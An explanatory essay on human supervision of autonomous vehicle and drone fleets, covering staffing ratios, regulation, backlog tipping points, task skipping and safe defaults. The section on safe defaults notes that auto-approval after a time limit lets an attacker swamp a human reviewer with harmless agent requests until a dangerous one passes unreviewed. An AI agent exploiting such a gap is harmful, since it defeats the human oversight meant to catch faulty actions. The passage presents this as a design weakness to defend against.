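In experiments up to 2008, summarised by Cummings and Mitchell, people controlled between 1 and 12 simulated aircraft, or up to 8 ground vehicles. In a 2021 field exercise, one person supervised many more. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) give an unqualified yes to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*

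The exercise, part of a Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) programme, took place at Fort Campbell, a US Army base with a mock town for urban combat training. Small drones and ground robots searched buildings for printed markers that stood for hostile fighters, explosives and intelligence. One person, the swarm commander, directed them through a virtual reality headset. On the main days of data collection, the swarm had 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones. The two kinds looked the same to the commander apart from a small mark.

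Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and an algorithm combined these with other data to estimate workload on a scale of 0 to 100. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2% were at 60 or above, the level that Adams and colleagues classified as overload. If the estimates were spread evenly over the 22.5 hours of recording, the commander was overloaded for about 43 minutes. In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, an interview about the study, Adams said overload lasted three to five minutes at a time, typically in stressful situations such as a day of very high winds. Afterwards the commanders told her they had never felt unable to continue.

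The fan-out formula would not have predicted this, because the commander directed the robots in groups rather than one by one. A single command, which Adams compares to a play called by a quarterback, sent a group to surround a building or search a street. If one 30-second command serves ten vehicles, the operator can run about ten times as many as when each vehicle needs its own command. The vehicles also handled routine problems by themselves. A drone with a low battery called a replacement and flew home, and a ground robot that the simulated enemy had put out of action drove to a medic. Preparing a new command raised the commander's workload, which fell once the vehicles had their orders.

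The result is less general than the title suggests, because only two people served as commanders and both had belonged to the project team for four years. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues used a model's average value for visual workload. The estimate therefore could not detect moments when a commander had too much to look at, a likely form of overload with a hundred vehicles on display. The noise meter failed often, and some shifts had no speech data. Both commanders worked together on the largest swarm, which had 140 real and 60 simulated vehicles, and no workload data survive from that shift.

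Counting only the commander also leaves out the people who prepared vehicles, changed batteries, watched for safety and ran the software that passed on commands. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an account of a swarm team in the same DARPA programme, lists five roles: a commander, a swarm operator, a health engineer, a field operations officer and field support staff. A delivery company would likewise get a much higher ratio of drones to people by counting only its remote pilots than by counting everybody needed to keep the drones flying.

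The exercise shows that trained people can direct a large swarm through group commands when the vehicles handle most problems on their own. It provides little evidence about an operator who has to answer a hundred separate requests, and Adams and colleagues did not compare the same commander's performance with different numbers of vehicles under the same conditions.

### A sudden change in fleet size

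Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) varied the number of drones in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, though with a much simpler task. Their 34 participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and participants then named its colour and rated their workload. Sixteen people saw between 4 and 20 drones, with the number changing by no more than two from clip to clip. The other 18 saw between 8 and 24, with changes of up to 16.

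Small changes in swarm size made little difference to accuracy, but they did affect how much work people felt they were doing. People rated a swarm as more work when they had just seen a slightly larger one than when they had just seen one of the same size, an effect Hunt and colleagues call workload residue. When the swarm suddenly grew by eight or more drones, accuracy was lower than when people had just seen a swarm of the final size, and after sudden decreases accuracy was slightly higher.

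A control room operator who takes over a colleague's vehicles, and suddenly goes from 8 to 16, could find this harder than supervising 16 all along. A shift plan based on how many vehicles an operator can supervise at a constant load would not account for this. But the study covered only watching, over a few seconds, and it compared averages without reporting significance tests. Hunt and colleagues note that in practice software can do most of the monitoring, leaving people to assign work and solve new problems. They also consider it impractical to define one swarm size that an operator can manage, because the limit varies with the task, the interface and the robots' behaviour.

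### Ratios in commercial service

The FlyTrex pilot in Texas supervises up to ten delivery drones, and Waymo has about 43 cars per remote agent. These ratios don't show how many vehicles an operator could safely supervise, but the formula can estimate how far apart each vehicle's requests must be. If each request takes 30 seconds and utilization is to stay below 70%, a car in a group of 43 has to drive for about half an hour between requests. For ten drones, seven minutes would be enough.

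A high ratio of systems to supervisors may therefore mean that the software rarely needs help or that the company accepts long waits, and the published figures are not enough to tell which. Waymo says its agents normally answer within seconds, which suggests that they have spare time on an ordinary day, but that is a poor guide to their workload on a day like 20 December.

### What the law limits

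By late 2026, few rules for autonomous vehicles set either a number of vehicles per person or a deadline for a human answer.

| Rule | Limits vehicles per person? | Limits response time? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing US drone rules | Yes, to one, unless the regulator approves more | No |
| Proposed US rules for drones beyond visual line of sight | In some operations | Apparently not |
| California's law on robotaxi emergency hotlines | No | Yes, for calls from first responders |
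| EU type-approval regulation for driverless vehicles (2022) | No | No |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act (2024) | No | No |

Adams explained in the interview that in the United States, one person may monitor several drones at once only with specific approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA's proposed Part 108 would replace case-by-case approval with general rules for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. According to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark proposed rule may open American skies to expanded commercial drone deployments*, each company would have to name an operations supervisor with overall responsibility and, where needed, flight coordinators who directly oversee the aircraft. Neither position would require a pilot's certificate.

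The proposal limits the size of some fleets, but these limits don't determine how many drones each person supervises. A fleet of 50 could have one supervisor or ten. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) lists a maximum of 50 aircraft for demonstration flights and one for recreational flights, with no limit for flight tests. A company that wants a larger fleet than its permit allows needs an operating certificate, for which it must set up a safety management system, train its staff and pass validation tests.

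According to *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM*, an analysis in the trade publication Autonomy Global, the FAA's draft rule sets a ratio of drones to supervisors in some cases. On this reading, one supervisor may oversee a whole fleet of highly automated drones if the system has passed certain checks or the company employs a flight coordinator. Under more restrictive permits, each supervisor may monitor only one drone at a time.

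These provisions were not yet law in early December 2026. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the final version had been under White House review since 10 July and was due by 7 December. The Department of Transportation's chief of staff had said the final version would closely resemble the public proposal, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*.

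California's 30-second limit applies to phone calls from police officers and firefighters, not to requests from cars waiting at dark traffic lights. A company could meet the limit by moving agents from car requests to phone calls, but this would lengthen the backlog that led to the calls. After the power cut, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles said it was drafting standards for the "safety, accountability and responsiveness" of remote drivers, according to the Reuters story in Insurance Journal. Waymo's agents advise the cars but don't drive them, so a rule written only for remote drivers might not cover these agents.

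EU and British laws give companies duties but set no numerical requirements. The EU regulation provides for a remote intervention operator, who may assist a driverless vehicle but not drive it. The British Act makes a licensed operator responsible for journeys without a human driver and leaves the detailed requirements to later regulations.

### The case against a fixed ratio

Delivery companies would like one person to be responsible for a hundred drones or more, Adams said in the interview, because the business makes little sense otherwise. The fan-out formula supports their objection to a fixed ratio. A company that doubles the time its vehicles run without help can assign almost twice as many to each operator without increasing the workload. A legal limit of 14 would remove the reward for that improvement. It would also permit 14 vehicles that each need help every two minutes, which is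 more than three times what one person could handle at 30 seconds per request.

Rules can also outlast the technology they were written for. The Department of Transportation's chief of staff gave this as a reason for not making Part 108 too prescriptive, though he was talking about tracking and detection equipment. A ratio chosen for the drones of 2026 could be needlessly strict five years later.

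A staffing ratio has the advantage that an inspector can check it by counting people and vehicles. A regulator who judges staffing any other way needs request rates, service times and response times, which Waymo has treated as confidential. Companies that oppose ratios on the grounds that only actual workload matters have a weaker case if they won't disclose that workload.

A performance requirement for emergencies would avoid most of these problems. In the Reuters story on the power cut, Koopman said that regulators should demand proof that a company can handle an earthquake, and he and Cummings both called for additional permit requirements for fleets above a certain size. A regulator could specify the three figures in the reserve calculation and let the company decide how many operators to employ. It could then test the staffing with a drill in which a few hundred cars request help within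 a minute, and time the responses. Better software would let a company pass with fewer operators only if it also reduced requests during the emergency.

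## Stopping and clearing a growing backlog

A reserve of operators covers only the bursts its planners expected. When a larger burst comes, someone has to notice that the backlog will not clear by itself, then reduce it by cutting arrivals, removing waiting tasks or finishing tasks faster.

### Recognising the danger

To tell whether a backlog will clear, a manager needs to know the arrival and completion rates as well as the number of waiting tasks. In the invented example of a tipping point, an operator finishes 2*u* · exp(1 − *u*) tasks a minute, where *u* is the backlog divided by 10. With 16 tasks waiting, the operator finishes 1.76 a minute, so the backlog shrinks if tasks arrive at 1.5 a minute and grows if they arrive at 1.8.

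In Rudolph and Repenning's model, completions first rise as the backlog grows, then fall past the peak of the inverted U while the backlog keeps growing. Rudolph and Repenning suggest building an early-warning system on this sequence if it "withstands empirical scrutiny". The sequence depends on the model's inverted U, so it cannot count as evidence for that curve.

Even if the curve is right, the warning may come late. Suppose arrivals in the invented example jump from 1.5 to 4 a minute. Completions peak after 2.7 minutes, and the backlog passes the tipping point after 7.1. In the 4.4 minutes between, the operator finishes about eight tasks. That is less than one task short of the total at top speed, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Among fifty such operators, the shortfall would be about 40 tasks out of 440, roughly twice the normal random variation. The warning therefore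 works better for large teams than for a lone operator. It also fails if 25 tasks arrive at once, because the operator then skips the rising part of the curve.

Hospitals provide field data on overload, measured by occupied beds instead of waiting tasks. In *Stress on the Ward*, Scholtes (2020) used the records of 82,280 patients with conditions that carry a high risk of death, from 83 German hospitals. Mortality in the first seven days had a tipping point at an estimated 92.5% occupancy. Scholtes argues that such tipping points occur when managers run out of escalation measures and spare capacity, so staff have to ration care and make more errors under stress.

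*Past the Point of Speeding Up*, a study of 203 California hospitals, finds that patients stay longer as occupancy rises, but only up to a tipping point. Beyond it, hospitals discharge patients early to relieve congestion. Measured by time per patient, these hospitals speed up when they are most overloaded, the reverse of the proposed warning sign. Both studies look for an occupancy threshold, but the warning sign is a sequence that unfolds over minutes, so neither study tests it directly.

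Early discharges show why a warning system should count only tasks that operators handle correctly, as the 2002 model does. The systematic review *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work* reports that interruptions and multitasking are associated with more errors. A system that counts every closed request as completed would miss those errors.

Slow recovery from small disturbances is another possible sign. Researchers use it to detect approaching tipping points in other systems, such as ecosystems, because disturbances last longer as a system nears its tipping point. In the invented example, a few extra tasks fall to 37% of their initial number in about 5 minutes when 1.5 tasks arrive per minute, 9 minutes at 1.8 and 20 minutes at 1.95. But recovery also slows near full utilization in a queue with fixed capacity and no tipping point, so slow recovery shows that spare capacity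 is running out, whether or not a tipping point exists.

Software can also estimate the operator's workload directly. *Optimal Remote Estimation Over Use-Dependent Packet-Drop Channels* (Ward and Martins, 2016) uses the number of requests in the last few time steps, which any system can read from its own log. This count measures the demand on the operator but not how well the operator is coping. The brain and eye sensors that Gupta and Srivastava propose might detect strain earlier, but only if someone has measured how their readings relate to each operator's speed and accuracy.

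### Recovering from thirty waiting tasks

Suppose the hypothetical operator has 30 tasks waiting. New tasks arrive at 1.5 a minute, and the operator finishes about 0.81 a minute. The tipping point is about 19.6 tasks. The table compares several interventions, with random variation left out.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Cut arrivals to 1.0 a minute | Backlog still grows, by 0.19 a minute at first |
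| Cut arrivals to 0.75 a minute | Below 19.6 tasks after 40 minutes |
| Cut arrivals to 0.5 a minute | Below 19.6 tasks after 18 minutes |
| Stop all arrivals | Below 19.6 tasks after 9.4 minutes |
| Remove 8 tasks | 22 remain, and the backlog grows again |
| Remove 12 tasks | 18 remain, falling to 10 after 26 minutes |
| Remove 15 tasks | 15 remain, falling to 10 after 12 minutes |
| Remove 6 tasks and cut arrivals to 1.0 a minute | Below 19.6 tasks after 14 minutes |

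Cutting arrivals by a third, to 1.0 a minute, does not shrink the backlog. The operator could easily handle that rate with a shorter queue, but is currently completing only 0.81 tasks a minute. Arrivals have to fall below 0.81 a minute and stay there long enough to keep the backlog from growing back. If the manager stops all arrivals for only five minutes, about 25 tasks are still waiting when arrivals resume at 1.5 a minute, and the backlog returns to 30 about nine minutes later.

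Removing tasks works immediately if fewer than 19.6 remain. Removing 12 leaves little margin, because the backlog starts growing again if just two of them come straight back. The last row shows that two interventions can succeed together when each would fail alone. Lowering arrivals to 1.0 a minute raises the tipping point to about 26.8 tasks, so removing six is enough as long as arrivals stay low until the backlog has fallen below 19.6.

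A backlog gets harder to clear the longer the manager waits. If the manager does nothing for 11 minutes, 40 tasks are waiting and the operator finishes only 0.4 tasks a minute. The manager then has to cut arrivals below that rate or remove more than 20 tasks from the queue.

These figures apply only if the waiting tasks cause the slowdown. If long unbroken work has slowed the operator instead, removing tasks helps mainly by making time for rest. If tasks normally arrive at more than 2 a minute, the backlog returns after any clearance unless the manager permanently reduces arrivals or adds capacity.

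### What each measure changes

| Measure | What it changes | Cost | When it makes matters worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause new missions | Arrivals | Lost service | Vehicles on their way back send more requests than they would have sent on their missions |
| Group alarms with one cause | Arrivals and waiting tasks | Less attention to each alarm | An unrelated fault ends up in the group |
| Let the software decide | Arrivals | No human check | Its mistakes come back as longer tasks |
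| Drop requests or let them expire | Waiting tasks | Work left undone | The sender asks again |
| Hand tasks to a colleague | Waiting tasks per operator | Briefing time | The colleague is also close to overload |
| Check more quickly | Service time | More missed faults | The faults return while the queue is still long |
| Release tasks more slowly | The operator's recent workload | Longer waits during rest | The backlog, not past work, causes the slowdown |
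| Add staff | Capacity | Wages and coordination | Training or briefing takes operators away from the queue |

Grouping alarms is the least disruptive measure when many of them share a cause and a single answer resolves them all. If 15 of the 30 waiting tasks can be grouped this way, they count as one task, which leaves 16, and the backlog clears with no request dropped. The danger is that the software may group tasks that need different answers. An operator who tells 15 cars to cross a dark intersection may not notice that one of them stopped because a pedestrian had fallen in front of it.

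Letting the software decide is most dangerous when it asks the operator only about cases it cannot handle. Letting it decide is safer when its requests are only precautions, like the checks at dark traffic signals that Waymo can now switch off for a region that has lost power.

Letting old requests expire saves time only if the operator doesn't start on them shortly before they expire. If an answer is worthless after 10 minutes, requests wait 12 minutes in the queue, and the operator works in order of arrival, every answer comes too late, even though the operator is never idle. With the same effort, the operator could answer some requests in time by discarding those that can't be answered before they expire, or by answering the newest first.

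An operator with 30 tasks waiting would have to cut the time spent checking each one by almost half to keep up with 1.5 arrivals a minute. Cutting it by exactly half would raise completions to 1.62 a minute, but if one in ten of those tasks came back immediately, only 1.46 a minute would be finished for good, and the backlog would grow.

The benefit of a second operator depends on how the two divide the work. If each takes half the list, each has 15 tasks waiting and finishes 1.8 a minute, for a total of 3.6. If both work from a shared list and feel the pressure of all 30 tasks, together they finish only 1.62 a minute. A one-minute briefing during which neither finishes a task would then make the help fail, because the list would grow to 31.5 tasks and the pair would finish only 1.47 a minute, slower than new tasks arrive. Separate lists are therefore safer here, although a shared list shortens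 waits on ordinary days.

Releasing tasks more slowly has opposite effects in the two models. If past work slows the operator, a rest can speed up later work enough to make up for the lost time. If the backlog slows the operator, a five-minute rest increases a backlog of 30 tasks to 37.5, and the operator then finishes 0.48 tasks a minute instead of 0.81.

If seeing a long list slows the operator, the software could show only ten tasks at a time. On the invented curve, the operator would finish 2 tasks a minute even with 30 waiting. This form of task release control needs no rest and drops no tasks, but the software has to rank the hidden tasks well enough to bring urgent ones forward. Whether it would work depends on why operators slow down, so it would be worth testing in an experiment.

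### Which tasks to skip, and how carefully to check the rest

Dropping tasks can be the best policy even for an ideal operator. In one example from Srivastava and colleagues, the operator has ten tasks and 30 seconds, and the chance of a correct decision after *t* seconds is 1 / [1 + exp(5 − *t*)]. If the operator spends three seconds on each task, they make 1.2 correct decisions on average. The best plan is to drop six tasks and spend 7.5 seconds on each of the other four, which raises the average to 3.7.

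This result depends on the S-shaped curve, in which the first few seconds spent on a task add very little value. If every second added less value than the one before, dividing the time equally among all ten tasks would be best. An operator who can recognise most dangerous requests at a glance therefore has much less reason to skip tasks.

When tasks lose value as they wait, as in the other queue that Srivastava and colleagues study, the best amount of time to spend on each task rises as the queue gets shorter. Checks in such a queue should therefore become more thorough as the backlog clears.

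Gupta and Srivastava combine this choice with the operator's fatigue. For an operator whose cognitive state has risen above its best level through work, the recommendation changes in this order as the queue grows:

1. Handle the next task with high precision.
2. Handle it with normal precision.
3. Rest.
4. Skip the task.

For an operator at or below the best level, the order is the same without the rest.

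The order follows from how long each action takes. Every waiting task adds a fixed penalty per minute, so shorter actions become preferable as the queue grows. Rest comes after normal work because the proof assumes that resting takes less time on average than a task. That assumption fails when an exhausted operator needs several minutes of rest and a task takes one minute, as in the earlier example of the threshold rule.

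Gupta and Srivastava prove that each change in the best action happens at a single queue length if the queue almost never empties and the actions differ enough in duration. Outside these conditions, they calculate cases in which, as the queue grows, skipping is best, then stops being best, then becomes best again. An operator who receives such erratic advice may stop trusting it.

The advice to skip also depends on the consequences of skipping. In the model, skipping a task earns nothing and takes a short, fixed time, but does no harm afterwards. Gupta and Srivastava report that if skipping is quick enough, it becomes the best action almost everywhere. They also find that an underloaded operator should skip tasks until the queue is short, because the model's operators work slowly when they have had too little to do. Applied literally, this would mean a rested operator discarding requests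 at the start of a shift. Gupta and Srivastava recommend controlling the arrival rate so that skipping is not the best choice.

Ward and Martins study an operator who ignores more requests as they become more frequent. The operator tracks a moving target in a drone's video, on which the software draws a region predicted to contain the target. If the target is outside the region, the operator receives a request to record the target's position, but may ignore it in favour of more urgent work. A small region produces many requests, so the operator ignores more of them, while a large region produces few requests but gives a poor estimate of where the target is.

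The software can therefore reduce the load before a queue forms by asking the operator only when its estimate is far off. Ward and Martins prove that a threshold on the size of the error is best among rules that treat errors in both directions alike, provided the operator rarely ignores a request. In their numerical example, the proof covers only operators who ignore fewer than 2% of requests, which excludes the overloaded operators for whom the rule would matter most. Their calculations still gave threshold rules for all the higher probabilities of ignoring a request that they tried.

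All three papers rely on proofs and calculations, and none tested its policy on people. Gupta and Srivastava propose such experiments as a next step. Until someone runs them, the order of actions is more useful to a designer than the exact queue lengths at which the model switches between them.

### Safe defaults

When requests expire or operators skip them, the system has to do something without an answer. No default is safe everywhere.

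| Default | Protects when | Harms when |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The vehicle is out of the way | It blocks a road, a railway crossing or an ambulance |
| Continue | The last instructions still fit the situation | The request was about a danger ahead |
| Return home | The route is clear and the battery lasts | Bad weather lies on the route, or the whole fleet turns back at once |
| Refuse the action | Waiting does no damage | The action would have stopped a leak or an attack |
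| Approve the action | Somebody can easily undo it | It destroys data or releases a weapon |

Unlike the other defaults, automatic approval after a time limit lets a request go ahead if nobody reviews it in time. The hypothetical reviewer from the section on short queues receives 60 requests an hour from software agents, three of them faulty. Working carefully, the reviewer handles 30 requests an hour and catches 90% of the faulty ones among them. The system approves the other 30 without review when they reach the time limit.

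| Policy | Faults missed per hour | Sound requests refused per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Rush through all 60 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Check 30 carefully, approve the rest | 1.65 | 0 |
| Check 30 carefully, refuse the rest | 0.15 | 28.5 |

Automatic approval lets through more faults than hurried checks do, though the queue looks equally healthy under both. An attacker can also easily exploit it by sending enough harmless requests to keep the reviewer busy until a dangerous one reaches the time limit and is approved automatically. Automatic refusal is far safer here, but it blocks half of the sound work. It also adds to the arrivals if the software agents resubmit refused requests.

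A default that is safe for one vehicle can fail when many vehicles use it at once. If 30 delivery drones fly home together to a single landing pad and each occupies it for a minute, the last one has to stay in the air for almost half an hour. Designers should therefore test a default with the largest number of vehicles that a single event could affect, as they would when calculating a staff reserve.

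A good default can also prevent a tipping point, as in the earlier example of tasks that lapse, because it takes unfinished tasks out of the queue. But a default finishes a task only if it leaves no follow-up work for anyone. A car that pulls over safely still needs someone to get it moving again, so the default has only postponed its request. That may be enough for the operator if the postponed work returns gradually after the burst.

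### Rules set beforehand

Someone has to decide when to pause missions or drop tasks, and an overloaded team is badly placed to do so. Rudolph and Repenning argue that experience misleads people, because below the tipping point a little more effort always brings the backlog down, so they learn that effort works. As the tipping point approaches, mounting pressure also narrows their attention and makes the danger harder to see.

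Tasks keep arriving while an operator stops to think. At 1.5 arrivals a minute, the invented operator normally has about four tasks waiting and could stop for ten minutes without passing the tipping point. With 18 waiting, a two-minute pause adds three tasks and leads to collapse. Rudolph and Repenning conclude that following existing procedures without question may be safest when routine problems pile up. They recommend questioning those procedures when there is slack.

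Rudolph and Repenning give the example of a rule that climbing teams use on Mount Everest: on the day of the final ascent, everyone must turn back by a fixed time, whether or not they have reached the summit. Lack of oxygen impairs judgement at that height, so the team makes the decision before it sets out. They mention a disaster in which nine people died, including two experienced guides, after climbers broke such rules.

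A control room could set a backlog size at which it pauses new missions. That threshold has to be low enough to allow for the time the pause takes to work. Suppose, in the invented example, that tasks arrive at 4 a minute during a burst and a pause takes three minutes to bring arrivals back to 1.5 a minute. If the pause starts when 12 tasks are waiting, the backlog stops growing at between 18 and 19, just below the tipping point. Starting the pause at 13 would be too late to keep the backlog below that point.

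Such a low trigger also causes false alarms. With random arrivals at the normal 1.5 a minute, the backlog first reaches 12 after about 77 minutes on average but takes about ten hours to reach the tipping point, so most of the pauses would be unnecessary. The manager could avoid many of them by pausing only when the arrival rate is also high, but would then miss a collapse that begins without a burst. More false alarms are acceptable for survey drones, where a pause does little harm, than for an ambulance service, where it does a lot.

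A fixed rule also means that nobody has to argue for a pause under pressure. In San Francisco, Waymo suspended its ride service almost an hour after confirmation requests rose far above normal. The published record doesn't show how the company made that decision, but a trigger tied to the number of unanswered requests could have started the pause earlier.

Rudolph and Repenning limit their argument to problems for which the organisation already has a suitable response. When an event is new and no such response exists, following the procedure faster only repeats the mistake, and people have to step back and rethink. Many crises require rethinking but leave little time for it. In the Mann Gulch wildfire, the fire was far larger than the firefighters had expected and was approaching too fast for long reflection.

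Such cases are hard to judge even afterwards. One example is the aircraft carrier that sent a damaged plane to an airfield on land. Karl Weick and Karlene Roberts, who first analysed that night, attributed what happened to a breakdown in the crew's attention to one another. Rudolph and Repenning agree about the events before the diversion, but suggest that the diversion itself may have pulled the crew back from a tipping point by removing one demand. Nobody can know what would have happened if all the planes had stayed in the queue.

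A short, compulsory pause to think may be a workable compromise. Rudolph and Repenning describe preliminary observations of simulated emergencies in which inexperienced doctors, under time pressure, considered too few diagnoses and chose the wrong treatment. When trainers required them to think aloud and ask colleagues to help list four or five symptoms and hypotheses, the doctors often found a better solution in less than two minutes. Even two minutes would be too long for an operator with 18 tasks waiting, unless a colleague or a safe default handles new arrivals.
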